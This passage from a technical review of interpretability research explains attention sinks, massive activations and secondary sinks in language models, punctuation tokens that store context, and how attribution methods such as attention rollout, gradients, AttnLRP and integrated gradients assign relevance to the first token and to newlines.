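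*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same text on models that replace some ordinary attention layers with linear attention, which needs less computation. Massive activations again appeared mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same text produced a sink only at BOS. Whether a full stop becomes a sink therefore depends on the model, and an eight-token text is weak evidence about later full stops in a long prompt.

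*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces these extra sinks to the starting vectors of full stops and newlines. The rescaling before each attention step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The starting vectors of full stops and newlines point in nearly the same direction as the vector of these weights, so this step makes them unusually long. They then develop much as the first token's vector does. By contrast, in nearly all the models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations in first position but rarely anywhere else.

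### Active and dormant heads

How much attention a sink receives also depends on the kind of text. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia articles but to other tokens on GitHub code. Setting the head's output to zero made predictions much worse on code but barely changed them on Wikipedia. They call a head active where it adds substantially to the hidden states and dormant where it adds little. This head switches between the two depending on the kind of text, while Gemma's apostrophe head switches from one token to the next. The same newline could therefore receive quite different scores in a program and in a contract because different heads are dormant.

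To see how such heads arise, Guo and colleagues trained small models on sequences of characters that begin with BOS. The next character is usually drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters it is a copy of the character before the trigger. A one-layer model learned to attend to that earlier character at triggers and to BOS everywhere else, while its feed-forward part handled the random draws. They attribute the sink to a feedback loop in training. As BOS gets more attention, its value vector shrinks, so attending to BOS changes the output less and the model can attend to it more.

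Training a three-layer version with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual training algorithm, eliminated the huge hidden state at BOS but not the attention sink. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together in language models, but at least in this small setting, a sink can exist without a massive activation.

### Secondary sinks in reasoning traces

A token can also become a sink after behaving normally for many layers. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, looked for such tokens in models from 11 families, using reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written for competition mathematics problems. At every layer, they identified sinks by the same test as Cunningham and Muça Cirone, a cosine similarity above 0.95 with BOS. Primary sinks form at the same layer as the BOS sink and last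 as long. Secondary sinks form later, persist for 2 to 22 layers, and receive less attention than BOS. In the model that wrote the traces, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one trace behaved normally until layer 22, then took on the high-norm hidden states and low-norm keys and values of BOS.

The table gives results for some of the models on the same 30 traces.

| Model | Layers where most secondary sinks form | Secondary sinks in 30 traces |
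|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | – | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22 | 75 |
| Qwen2-7B | 14–19 | 7 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 12–14 | 68,709 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 134 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7–9 | 33,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 38 |

Secondary sinks are common in Qwen models and in models derived from them. CodeLlama and Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral, had none. Counts vary within the Qwen family, even between models of the same size. QwQ-32B had about one per trace, while Qwen3-32B had more than 1,100. In Qwen3-32B they form just after the BOS sink, which appears at layer 6, so "middle layers" is a loose description.

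Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, because they become far more common after additional training on mathematics. The difference between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B is very large, but the two models also use different settings for rotary position encoding, and the test texts were all mathematics. Wong and colleagues leave open whether secondary sinks affect the text a model generates.

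They describe the affected tokens as semantically uninformative, which fits newlines better than the other tokens on the list. In Qwen3-14B, newlines made up about 20% of secondary sinks, and the digits 1, 0, 9 and 2 together about 32%. A digit in a mathematical solution may well be part of the answer. An analyst who greys out BOS and punctuation would miss the digit sinks, and could mistake attention to one of them for reliance on a number.

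Wong and colleagues traced the conversion in the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to the feed-forward part of layer 22, which turns vectors with little similarity to the BOS state into very long vectors that point in almost the same direction as that state. The preparation starts earlier, since by layer 19 the future sinks already form a separate cluster from other uninformative tokens. Replacing a future sink's activations with those of an average token often prevented the conversion, and later replacements worked better.

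Once converted, such a token has little room for information of its own, but it may still carry some. A vector with a cosine of 0.95 to the BOS state can have a component perpendicular to that state that is 31% of the vector's length. In earlier layers, before the conversion, the newline could also have stored information.

### Extra attention without a sink

Punctuation can attract more attention than its neighbours without being a sink in this sense. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found large errors in their predictions of Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states, concentrated on newlines, punctuation and other tokens at clause boundaries. They suspected that these tokens were sinks. Boundary tokens did receive 1.4 to 1.7 times more attention per occurrence than content tokens. But their median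 magnitude in the dimensions that carry massive activations was 0.71, against 0.73 for content tokens. The values had a single peak, with no separate group of extreme cases.

Even with a ratio of 1.5, a boundary token gets far less attention than BOS. Suppose BOS takes 80% of a head's attention in a text of 1,000 tokens. The other tokens share the remaining 20%, which is about 0.0002 each, so a boundary token would get 1.5 times that, or about 0.0003.

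The small models trained with stochastic gradient descent kept their sink without massive activations, so the absence of massive activations can't settle the matter alone. Adler and colleagues' second piece of evidence is stronger: the queries that attend to boundary tokens are not the ones that attend to BOS. If newlines were taking the overflow from BOS, the same queries should have favoured both. In Llama-3.2-3B, then, queries seem to attend to punctuation for some reason other than surplus attention. This evidence comes from an appendix on that one model, from a family in which Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks, and it may not hold for Qwen.

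### Summaries stored at punctuation

A comma's hidden state may summarize the clause before it, which would give later tokens a reason to attend to it. The best evidence comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story breaks off after "John feels very". They measured the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous", then replaced the value vectors at chosen tokens with those from a story with the preferences reversed, while holding all attention weights fixed.

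| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase about parties, including its comma | −75% |
| The words of the phrase, without the comma | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words that state the preference. In a second version, a full stop ended each phrase and irrelevant text followed it. With no irrelevant text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. So the model depended more on the stored summary as more irrelevant text followed the phrases. Tigges and colleagues expect summaries to matter more in longer contexts, but 22 tokens is far fewer than 12,000.

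They found the same pattern in real film reviews. A single direction in the model's hidden states captures much of what it represents about sentiment, so they erased sentiment by removing each state's component along that direction. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Erasing the direction at every token lowered accuracy to 62%. Erasing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, although commas are a small minority of tokens. Erasing random directions at every token changed almost nothing. Replacing each comma's entire state with the average comma's state lowered accuracy by 19 points, which suggests that nearly all the review-specific information the commas contributed to this task was about sentiment.

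An attribution method that scores hidden states could reasonably give such a comma a high score. The comma has little meaning of its own, but the model relies on the meaning of the clause before it. Filtering out the comma removes part of the evidence that the clause mattered.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) looked for stored context of any kind. They compressed one token's hidden states from all layers into a single vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from determiners such as "the" and from punctuation, and worst from nouns. This method shows what information can be recovered from a token's hidden states, which may be more than the model uses.

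To test whether models use punctuation, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted it from the input. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 5.1 percentage points across four models on BABILong-4k, which scatters facts through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. It fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. The larger drop on long texts supports the idea that punctuation serves as memory. But deleting punctuation also makes sentence boundaries harder to find and the text less like the training data, so the experiment can't show that lost memory caused the drop.

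Other results suggest that punctuation's role varies greatly between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. One layer at a time, they set the hidden states of full stops and question marks to zero, and in a separate test did the same to all the other tokens. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed in the first test, and as sufficient if accuracy survived the second. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and none of Gemma's.

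The GPT-2 figure probably overstates how much the full stops store. In GPT-2's last five layers the question mark alone was sufficient, and in the example prompts the question mark is the final token. A causal model predicts the answer from the final position, so the information it uses has to be gathered there, whatever that token is. Zeroing is also a crude test, because it creates hidden states that never occur in normal use.

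In a gentler test, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state of the first full stop with its state from another prompt, then asked about a fact from that other prompt. DeepSeek's answers matched that fact about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, and about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect on Gemma. So a full stop can carry a whole sentence's content, but in DeepSeek it seems to do so only around layer 4, and Gemma appears not to rely on it.

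### Steering attention toward function words

If punctuation stores useful context, a model might do better when it attends to punctuation more. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tests this by adding a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax normalises it. Attention to these tokens from five tokens away then rose by 16% to 24%.

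Predictions did not improve reliably. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant change, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse by as much as 5 percentage points, though in only two runs. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, a net effect of about zero. The study did not check whether attention also rose at long distances, where a stored summary should help most, so the null results there are less decisive.

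These results are compatible with those of Tigges and colleagues, who changed the information held at the commas and left attention unchanged. The steering test mainly changed how much each comma contributed to later tokens, and the original amount may already have been about right. The test does, however, undermine the use of attention to punctuation as a measure of how much the punctuation helps.

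The same study also added commas between neighbouring content words, as a rough imitation of clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word by 0.007, while inserting random content words at random places lowered it by 0.029. The study attributes the difference to each new comma supplying a fresh hidden state in which context can accumulate. But a comma in a plausible place is also less disruptive than a stray word, which could also account for the difference. Less disruption is a harder explanation to apply to Llama-3.2-3B, because adding commas improved the target's rank among some 128,000 candidates over the unaltered text. At a distance of 50 tokens, the rank improved by about 3,300 places with commas and 280 with random words.

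### Counting characters from the last newline

Many documents in training data, such as old emails and court rulings, have a fixed maximum line width. To predict where a line ends, a model must track how many characters have appeared since the last newline, although its input consists of tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines are limited to 50 characters, the current line has used 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs 10 characters but only 8 remain, so the model predicts a newline.

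The character count begins in the first layer, where several heads use the last newline as a local sink. For the first few tokens of a line, such a head attends only to the newline. Its attention then spreads over recent tokens, and eventually the newline drops out of its range. The amount of attention on the newline therefore indicates how far along the line the current token is. An average token has about four characters, so if a head attends only to the newline for $s$ tokens and then has a range of $r$ tokens, it contributes an estimate of about $4s$ characters while it attends to the newline and about $4(s+r)$ once it no longer does. With $s=5$ and $r=10$, these would be 20 and 60. The head then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. One head's estimate is rough, but different heads switch at different distances, and their sum is much more precise. Five heads in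 the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

In this system, a newline's hidden state also represents the width of the line that it ends. Later heads compare that width with the current character count and attend to the newline when the count is slightly below the width. Each of these heads responds most strongly at a different number of remaining characters. Near the end of its layers, the model combines the estimate of remaining space with a representation of the word it is about to produce, and predicts a line break if the word is too long to fit.

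Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the hidden states. The count occupies a six-dimensional part of the state, and erasing that part hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a newline. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". They also inserted "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, while keeping the line's length the same. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

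These heads show that a head with a sink-like attention pattern can still affect the output. A heatmap might show heavy attention to a newline and a small contribution from its content, which looks like surplus attention, but moving the newline would change the output. The head relies on the positions of newlines, and only those in the last few lines are relevant. It is less clear how often this matters in an ordinary prompt, because fixed-width text is a special case and Gurnee and colleagues studied one model in detail.

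### Newlines in a fixed prefix

Chat templates usually begin every prompt in the same way, for example with BOS, a marker that opens the system's turn, the word "system" and a newline. That newline has the same hidden state in every conversation, for the same reason that BOS does. Position $i$ can receive information only from positions 1 to $i$, so its state after layer $l$ is a function of the tokens up to that point,

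$$h_i^{(l)}=F_{l,i}(t_1,\dots,t_i),$$

where $F_{l,i}$ depends only on the model's weights and the position. If the first $m$ tokens are always the same, the states at all $m$ positions are constant in every layer, and so are their keys and values. Nothing the user types can change them. Wong and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the two template tokens after BOS are primary sinks along with it.

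The state of a newline in the body of a prompt can depend on the text before it. Suppose two contracts are identical except that one has the line "Payment is due on 5 March" and the other has "9 March". The newline at the end of the line is the same token at the same position in both, but $t_1,\dots,t_i$ differ in one digit. The newline's state can therefore differ too, and can pass the date on to later tokens. It may not do so in a layer where the newline is a secondary sink, because both states would be close to that of BOS.

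The constant part of the prompt ends at the first token that varies. If a template inserts today's date near the top, the state of every later newline can depend on the date. The template tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply are identical in every conversation, but they come after the message, so their states can summarise it. If a developer uses the same system instructions for every request, the newlines in them have constant states. These states can't carry information about text that varies or comes later, but they may still summarise the instructions.

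## How explanation methods pass relevance to a sink

Attribution methods turn attention into relevance in different ways, so the same attention pattern can put the first token at the top of one method's ranking and at the bottom of another's. The choice of method matters more for a sink than for an ordinary token because a sink has a very large attention weight and a very short value vector.

### Raw attention and rollout

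When raw attention is used as relevance, the sink's high attention appears directly in the heatmap. An analyst can score a token by adding up the attention it receives from every position. Researchers also use this sum to detect sinks. Under one criterion in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a token is a sink if its sum exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each position's weights add up to 1, so the average sum is 1. In a 2,000-token text where every position gives BOS about 80% of its attention, BOS has a sum of about 1,600, so a heatmap of these sums shows little besides the sink.

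Abnar and Zuidema, who introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), added extra weights for the residual connection, the step in which a layer adds its output to the existing hidden state. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses, each layer's head-averaged attention matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$ counts for one half and the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every position where it is, for the other half:

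$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}.$$

For a prediction made at the final position, the last row of $R$ contains the score of every input token.

The multiplication enlarges the sink's share. Suppose every later position gives the first token an average attention of $a$ in each layer. Then $a/2$ of the score that is still elsewhere moves to the first position at each step. None of it moves out again, because the first position attends only to itself. After $L$ layers the first token has a share of

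$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{a}{2}\right)^{L}.$$

With $a=0.5$ and the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, that is 99%. Even $a=0.1$ gives 56%.

Rollout did worse than a random ranking when Achtibat and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B. They replaced the tokens of Wikipedia passages one at a time, once starting from the highest-scoring token and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A good ranking gives a large positive area. AttnLRP scored 10.93, a random ranking −0.07 and rollout −3.49, so the tokens that rollout ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest. Achtibat and colleagues don't attribute this to the sink. Rollout may do badly because it moves score toward the start of the text, while the next word often depends most on recent words.

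*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout only as a summary of how attention spreads, not as an account of how the hidden states change. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which rules it out for prompts of thousands of tokens.

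### Weighting attention by the value vector

A simple correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies. Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), measured this length after multiplying the vector by the head's output matrix $W_O$, so that it reflects what reaches the hidden state. The contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ is then $\alpha_{ij}\lVert v_jW_O\rVert$. The table shows this calculation for a head that attends to three tokens.

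| Token | Attention | Length of copied vector | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 12% |
| Content token A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Content token B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 18% |

The first token has the highest attention weight and the smallest contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in BERT, an encoder model whose inputs begin with a [CLS] token and contain [SEP] separators. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas received very large attention weights but generally contributed little, because their vectors tended to be shorter where the attention was higher. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) applies the same correction to a whole attention matrix, multiplying each token's column by the length of its copied vector, and compares the result with raw attention for finding passages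 that a model has made up.

The correction works within one layer, but a sink can regain high relevance when a method combines many layers. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested ALTI-Logit, which splits a logit into contributions from each layer. Within each attention block, it measures how much each copied vector contributes, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. The task was to explain why a model preferred the singular or plural form of a verb, so a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. In heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to the subject but also to BOS. AttnLRP's heatmaps were sparser and concentrated more on the subject.

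Those heatmaps cover only the five sentences with the largest logit differences, and Arras and colleagues do not report how much relevance BOS received. Across the dataset, the share of positive relevance that fell on the subject was 39% for AttnLRP and 29% for ALTI-Logit on Llama-3.2-1B, but 32% and 34% on GPT2-small. They could not explain why the order of the methods changes with the model family, so ALTI-Logit's weakness on Llama may have causes other than BOS.

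### Gradient sinks

Gradients can concentrate on a sink because they travel backward along the attention weights. Let $F$ be the target and $g_i=\partial F/\partial y_i$ its gradient with respect to a head's output at position $i$. A small change $\delta$ in the value vector $v_j$ changes $y_i$ by $\alpha_{ij}\delta$ at every position that attends to $j$. It doesn't affect the head's attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys. The target therefore changes by $\sum_{i\ge j}g_i\cdot\alpha_{ij}\delta$, which means that

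$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_j}=\sum_{i\ge j}\alpha_{ij}\,g_i.$$

The gradient on a token's value vector is the attention-weighted sum of the gradients at its own position and all later ones. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove this identity in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* and call a token where gradients concentrate this way a gradient sink.

The sum is larger when the gradients point in similar directions. If 1,000 positions each give the first token 0.8 of their attention, and each has a gradient of length 1 in the same direction, the gradient on the first value vector has length 800. If the directions are unrelated, most of the sum cancels and the length is only about $\sqrt{1000\times0.8^2}\approx25$. Chen and colleagues derive a general lower limit of $M^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ on the expected squared length, where $M$ is the total attention that the token receives and $\mu$ is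 the average gradient, the part that the gradients have in common.

The first token's key also receives gradients from later positions. Its query has a gradient of exactly zero, because the first position's attention weight on itself is always 1, whatever the query is.

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues took the gradient at the normalised input of each attention block and divided its length at the first token by its average length at the next 31 tokens. They did this for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, using 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and for two smaller models they trained themselves. The median ratios were typically between 10 and 100. In their 1-billion-parameter model, most of the excess came through the value vectors and a smaller part through the keys.

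These figures don't apply directly to an attribution heatmap, because Chen and colleagues differentiated the training loss, which sums prediction errors over all positions, while an analyst usually explains one logit at the final position $T$. In the last layer, only the hidden state at $T$ affects that logit, so $g_i$ is zero everywhere else and the sum has a single term, $\alpha_{T1}g_T$. In lower layers, more positions have nonzero gradients because information from them reaches $T$ through attention. A gradient sink can therefore form below the last layer, but it may differ considerably in size from the one under the training loss.

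Chen and colleagues also added up the gradients of all the sequences in a batch and then measured the length of the sum. This suits a study of training, since the optimiser uses the combined gradient. But it may favour the first position, because the hidden state there is nearly the same in every sequence and the gradients are more likely to agree than at a position where the words differ.

### Why a large gradient can give a small score

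Gradient times input depends on the vector as well as the gradient, and a sink's value vector is short. If the gradient on the first token's value is 50 times as large as an ordinary token's but the value vector is 20 times shorter, the product is 2.5 times as large, provided the angle between gradient and value vector is the same for both tokens. If the sink's gradient is nearly perpendicular to its value vector, the product can be close to zero.

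Normalisation reduces the gradient further. RMSNorm, the version that Llama and Qwen models use, divides a hidden state $x$ by the root mean square of its coordinates, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. On the way back, the gradient can grow by at most a factor of

$$\frac{\max_k|\gamma_k|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)},$$

where the $\gamma_k$ are the learned weights. The larger the hidden state, the less gradient passes through. In Llama-2-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, a massive activation of 2,622 gives a root mean square of at least $2622/\sqrt{4096}\approx41$. For a token whose coordinates are all around 0.2 in size, the root mean square is 0.2, so its limit is about 200 times higher.

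Chen and colleagues observed this damping at the first token. Gradients grew enormously inside the attention block, but in most layers the gradient on the hidden state was about the same size before and after the block's contribution. They argue that models develop massive activations during training because these activations limit the gradients at sinks. When they trained models with a weakened gradient on the value path, the massive activations largely disappeared but the attention sinks remained.

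McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tested the damping separately by deleting large coordinates of the sink's hidden state one at a time, in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. If damping depends on the state's overall size, the gradient should rise as the state's root mean square falls, and the product of the two should stay the same. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, which agrees with the prediction. However, deleting the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the test covers a narrow range.

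Normalisation has a stronger consequence for gradient times input than the upper limit suggests. If the target depends on the direction of $x$ and not on its length, then $F(cx)$ is the same for every positive $c$, and differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$\sum_k x_k\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}=0.$$

This sum is the token's gradient-times-input score. Once massive activations have formed, the first position can influence a later logit only through attention in the remaining layers. Each of those layers normalises the first position's hidden state before using it and adds little to it. The condition therefore holds approximately, and the hidden state's score should be close to zero even if the gradient at the normalised input is large. The score of the BOS embedding at the bottom of the model may not be close to zero, because the early layers add a great deal to the embedding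 and its length relative to those additions can affect the logit.

A model can depend strongly on a sink that has a near-zero score of this kind. Shrinking the sink's hidden state slightly has almost no effect, but setting its massive activations to zero can ruin the model's predictions, as it did in Llama-2-13B.

Gradient times input can explain the rest of the prompt poorly even when it gives BOS a low score. Arras and colleagues found its heatmaps very noisy on the verb-agreement task. In Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in 37% of sentences, compared with 24% for random scores and 88% for AttnLRP.

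### The AttnLRP rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for every operation in an attention head. When two numbers are multiplied, the AttnLRP rule gives each of them half of the relevance of the product. Write $p$ for a coordinate of the head's output, so that $y_{ip}=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_{jp}$. Without the small constant that prevents division by zero, the relevance of the attention weights and of the values is

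$$R(\alpha_{ij})=\sum_p\frac{\alpha_{ij}v_{jp}}{2y_{ip}}R(y_{ip}),\qquad R(v_{jp})=\sum_{i\ge j}\frac{\alpha_{ij}v_{jp}}{2y_{ip}}R(y_{ip}).$$

The half that goes to the values follows what each token contributed to the output, much as value-weighted attention does, except that contributions can also be negative. The other half goes to the attention weights, and from there the softmax rule passes it to the query–key scores $s_{ij}$:

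$$R(s_{ij})=s_{ij}\Big(R(\alpha_{ij})-\alpha_{ij}\sum_{n\le i}R(\alpha_{in})\Big).$$

The product rule then applies again and divides the relevance of $s_{ij}$ equally between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$.

The three-token example shows how these rules assign relevance to a sink. The query–key scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 produce attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the head's output has one coordinate, to which the tokens add 0.07, 0.40 and 0.10, and a relevance of 5.7.

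| Token | Relevance of value | Relevance of query–key score | Half passed to key | Value and key together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.35 | −3.20 | −1.60 | −1.25 |
| Content token A | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Content token B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The softmax rule gives the first token negative relevance because more attention to it would have meant less attention to the tokens that supplied most of the output. A heatmap of the scores' absolute values would make the first token half as bright as token A, although the first token added 12% of the output.

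Most of the original 5.7 is missing from the last column. The query receives −1.10, and a constant term in the softmax absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues include this term deliberately, because a softmax over $N$ tokens gives each token a weight of $1/N$ even when all the softmax's inputs are zero.

The first token's negative relevance also depends on the overall level of the attention scores, which has no effect on the head's output. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering all three by 2 leaves the attention weights unchanged. But the rule multiplies by the scores themselves, so their relevance becomes 0.09, −1.87 and −0.43. The total is still −2.21, but the first token's relevance has changed from strongly negative to slightly positive. The relevance that a sink receives through its key is therefore hard to interpret, even in sign.

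An older variant by Ali and colleagues, which Achtibat and colleagues call CP-LRP, avoids this by treating attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes to the values, so the three tokens get 0.70, 4.00 and 1.00. But the variant can't explain why the head attended where it did. On the Wikipedia test with Llama-2-7B, CP-LRP scored 7.85, compared with 10.93 for AttnLRP and 9.79 for a version of rollout that weights attention by its gradient.

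Both variants pass relevance through normalisation unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a linear approximation around zero. The usual approximation around the actual input would lose almost all the relevance to a constant term, for the same reason that gradient times input is close to zero when only the input's direction affects the output. This rule removes the damping that keeps a sink's gradient-times-input score low, which is probably an important reason why LRP heatmaps can be bright at BOS when plain gradients are only noisy.

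### The first position absorbs relevance

Under a causal mask, no hidden state depends on a later token, so as relevance travels down through the layers, it can stay where it is or move toward the start of the text, but not toward the end. Relevance at position 500 can go to any of the first 500 positions in the layer below, while relevance at position 1 can only stay there.

The first position is therefore absorbing, meaning that relevance entering it stays there, except for what constant terms take up. The mask alone causes this, both for plain gradients and for every variant of LRP. Attention sinks determine how fast relevance reaches the first position.

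Suppose that each layer moves a fraction $t$ of the remaining relevance to the first position. The share that has accumulated there after $L$ layers is

$$1-(1-t)^L.$$

If each layer transfers 3% of the relevance remaining on other tokens to the first token, about 57% of the total ends up there after the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B. At 1% per layer it would be 25%, and at 10% it would be 95%. In a model with 80 layers, 3% per layer would give the first token 91%. The first token's value vectors can therefore look negligible in every single layer and still give it most of the relevance in the final heatmap.

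This calculation is only an illustration. Real transfers differ between layers, and relevance can be negative, so relevance that arrives later may cancel what arrived earlier. The share can also exceed 100% if other tokens have negative relevance.

The relevance that builds up at BOS is the contribution of a constant, because the hidden state there is the same for every prompt. Heatmaps don't show relevance absorbed by an explicit constant term. When the model stores a constant at BOS instead, its relevance is assigned to an input token and looks like evidence from the text.

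The opening tokens of a fixed chat template absorb relevance as a group. Relevance can move from later tokens to earlier ones within the group, but it can't leave. In contrast, the layers below can pass relevance from a newline in the body of the prompt to the words before it. For example, a newline that summarises a clause about a payment date may have high relevance in layer 20 but low relevance at the input, where the date has the high score instead. A relevance map of hidden states and one of input tokens can therefore give the same newline different scores and both be correct.

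### Integrated gradients and the reference input

Integrated gradients compares the real input with a reference, so the score of BOS depends heavily on what the reference contains at that position. If BOS is the same in both, $x_i-x'_i=0$ and its score is zero, regardless of how the model uses it. If the reference has a zero vector or another token there, BOS can receive a large score.

A small example shows how relevance shifts between BOS and the content. Suppose the target is $F=bc$, where $b=1$ represents BOS and $c=4$ represents the content. The content can then affect the output only if BOS is present, roughly as a model might need its sink to process text normally. The reference sets the content to zero in every row.

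| BOS in the reference | Score of BOS | Score of content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 4 |

The scores in each row add up to 4, as the method guarantees, because $F$ is 4 for the real input and 0 for every reference. BOS has half the relevance in the first row and none in the last, although the model and prompt are the same.

In a real model, the result also depends on whether the replacement token forms a sink in first position. Llama-3.1-8B forms a sink from almost any first token, so swapping BOS for a comma may change the target very little. A model that has learned to form a sink only from BOS could lose the sink, and part of the resulting damage would then count toward BOS's score.

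Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because the analyst is free to choose the reference. They point out that an analyst who doesn't know the right explanation has no criterion for that choice, and that research on images found the common reference of all zeros can be a poor one. For language models, a score for BOS means little unless the analyst reports what replaced BOS in the reference.

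### Measured shares of relevance

Few researchers have measured how much relevance reaches the first token, since most exclude that token before they analyse the scores. Arora and colleagues report this measurement for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in an appendix. They chose 128 feed-forward neurons at random from each layer and ran the model on 1,000 web documents, each cut to its first 128 tokens. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts with the strongest positive activations and the 20 with the strongest negative ones, and attributed the neuron's activation to the input tokens. For neurons in the later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS).

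RelP, a relative of LRP, treats attention weights as constants and passes no relevance back through queries and keys. BOS must therefore have received its share of the relevance through its value vectors, which are short. This is what we would expect from an absorbing first position. RelP also conserves relevance, so anything a constant contributes to a neuron must be assigned to some token.

Arora and colleagues suggest that attention sinks cause BOS's large share of the relevance, but they didn't test this by changing BOS or the attention it receives. They also explained the most extreme activations of single neurons, not the model's output. A neuron could depend on BOS for a constant level of activation that other neurons cancel in later layers, so BOS could have a large share of the neuron's relevance but make little difference to the next token.

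Tan and colleagues first located the first wrong token in each failed output. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for a correct alternative token and applied AttnLRP to the contrast between it and the wrong one. They required that substituting the alternative would lead to a correct answer. This requirement excluded about two thirds of the failures on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval and on GAIA2.

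They also traced relevance between hidden states, which gives a graph with one node for every position in every layer. For 23 failures that the input heatmap had not explained, they divided the final position's relevance in each layer into a part from the first position, a part from other tokens and a remainder. They then computed the ratio

$$\frac{|\text{part from the first position}|}{\text{part from other tokens}+\text{remainder}}.$$

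The ratio averaged about 0.15 in the early layers of Qwen3-0.6B and between 0.27 and 0.36 in later layers. Its denominator leaves out the first position, so it isn't a share of the total. If all the parts are positive, ratios of 0.15 and 0.36 correspond to shares of about 13% and 26%.

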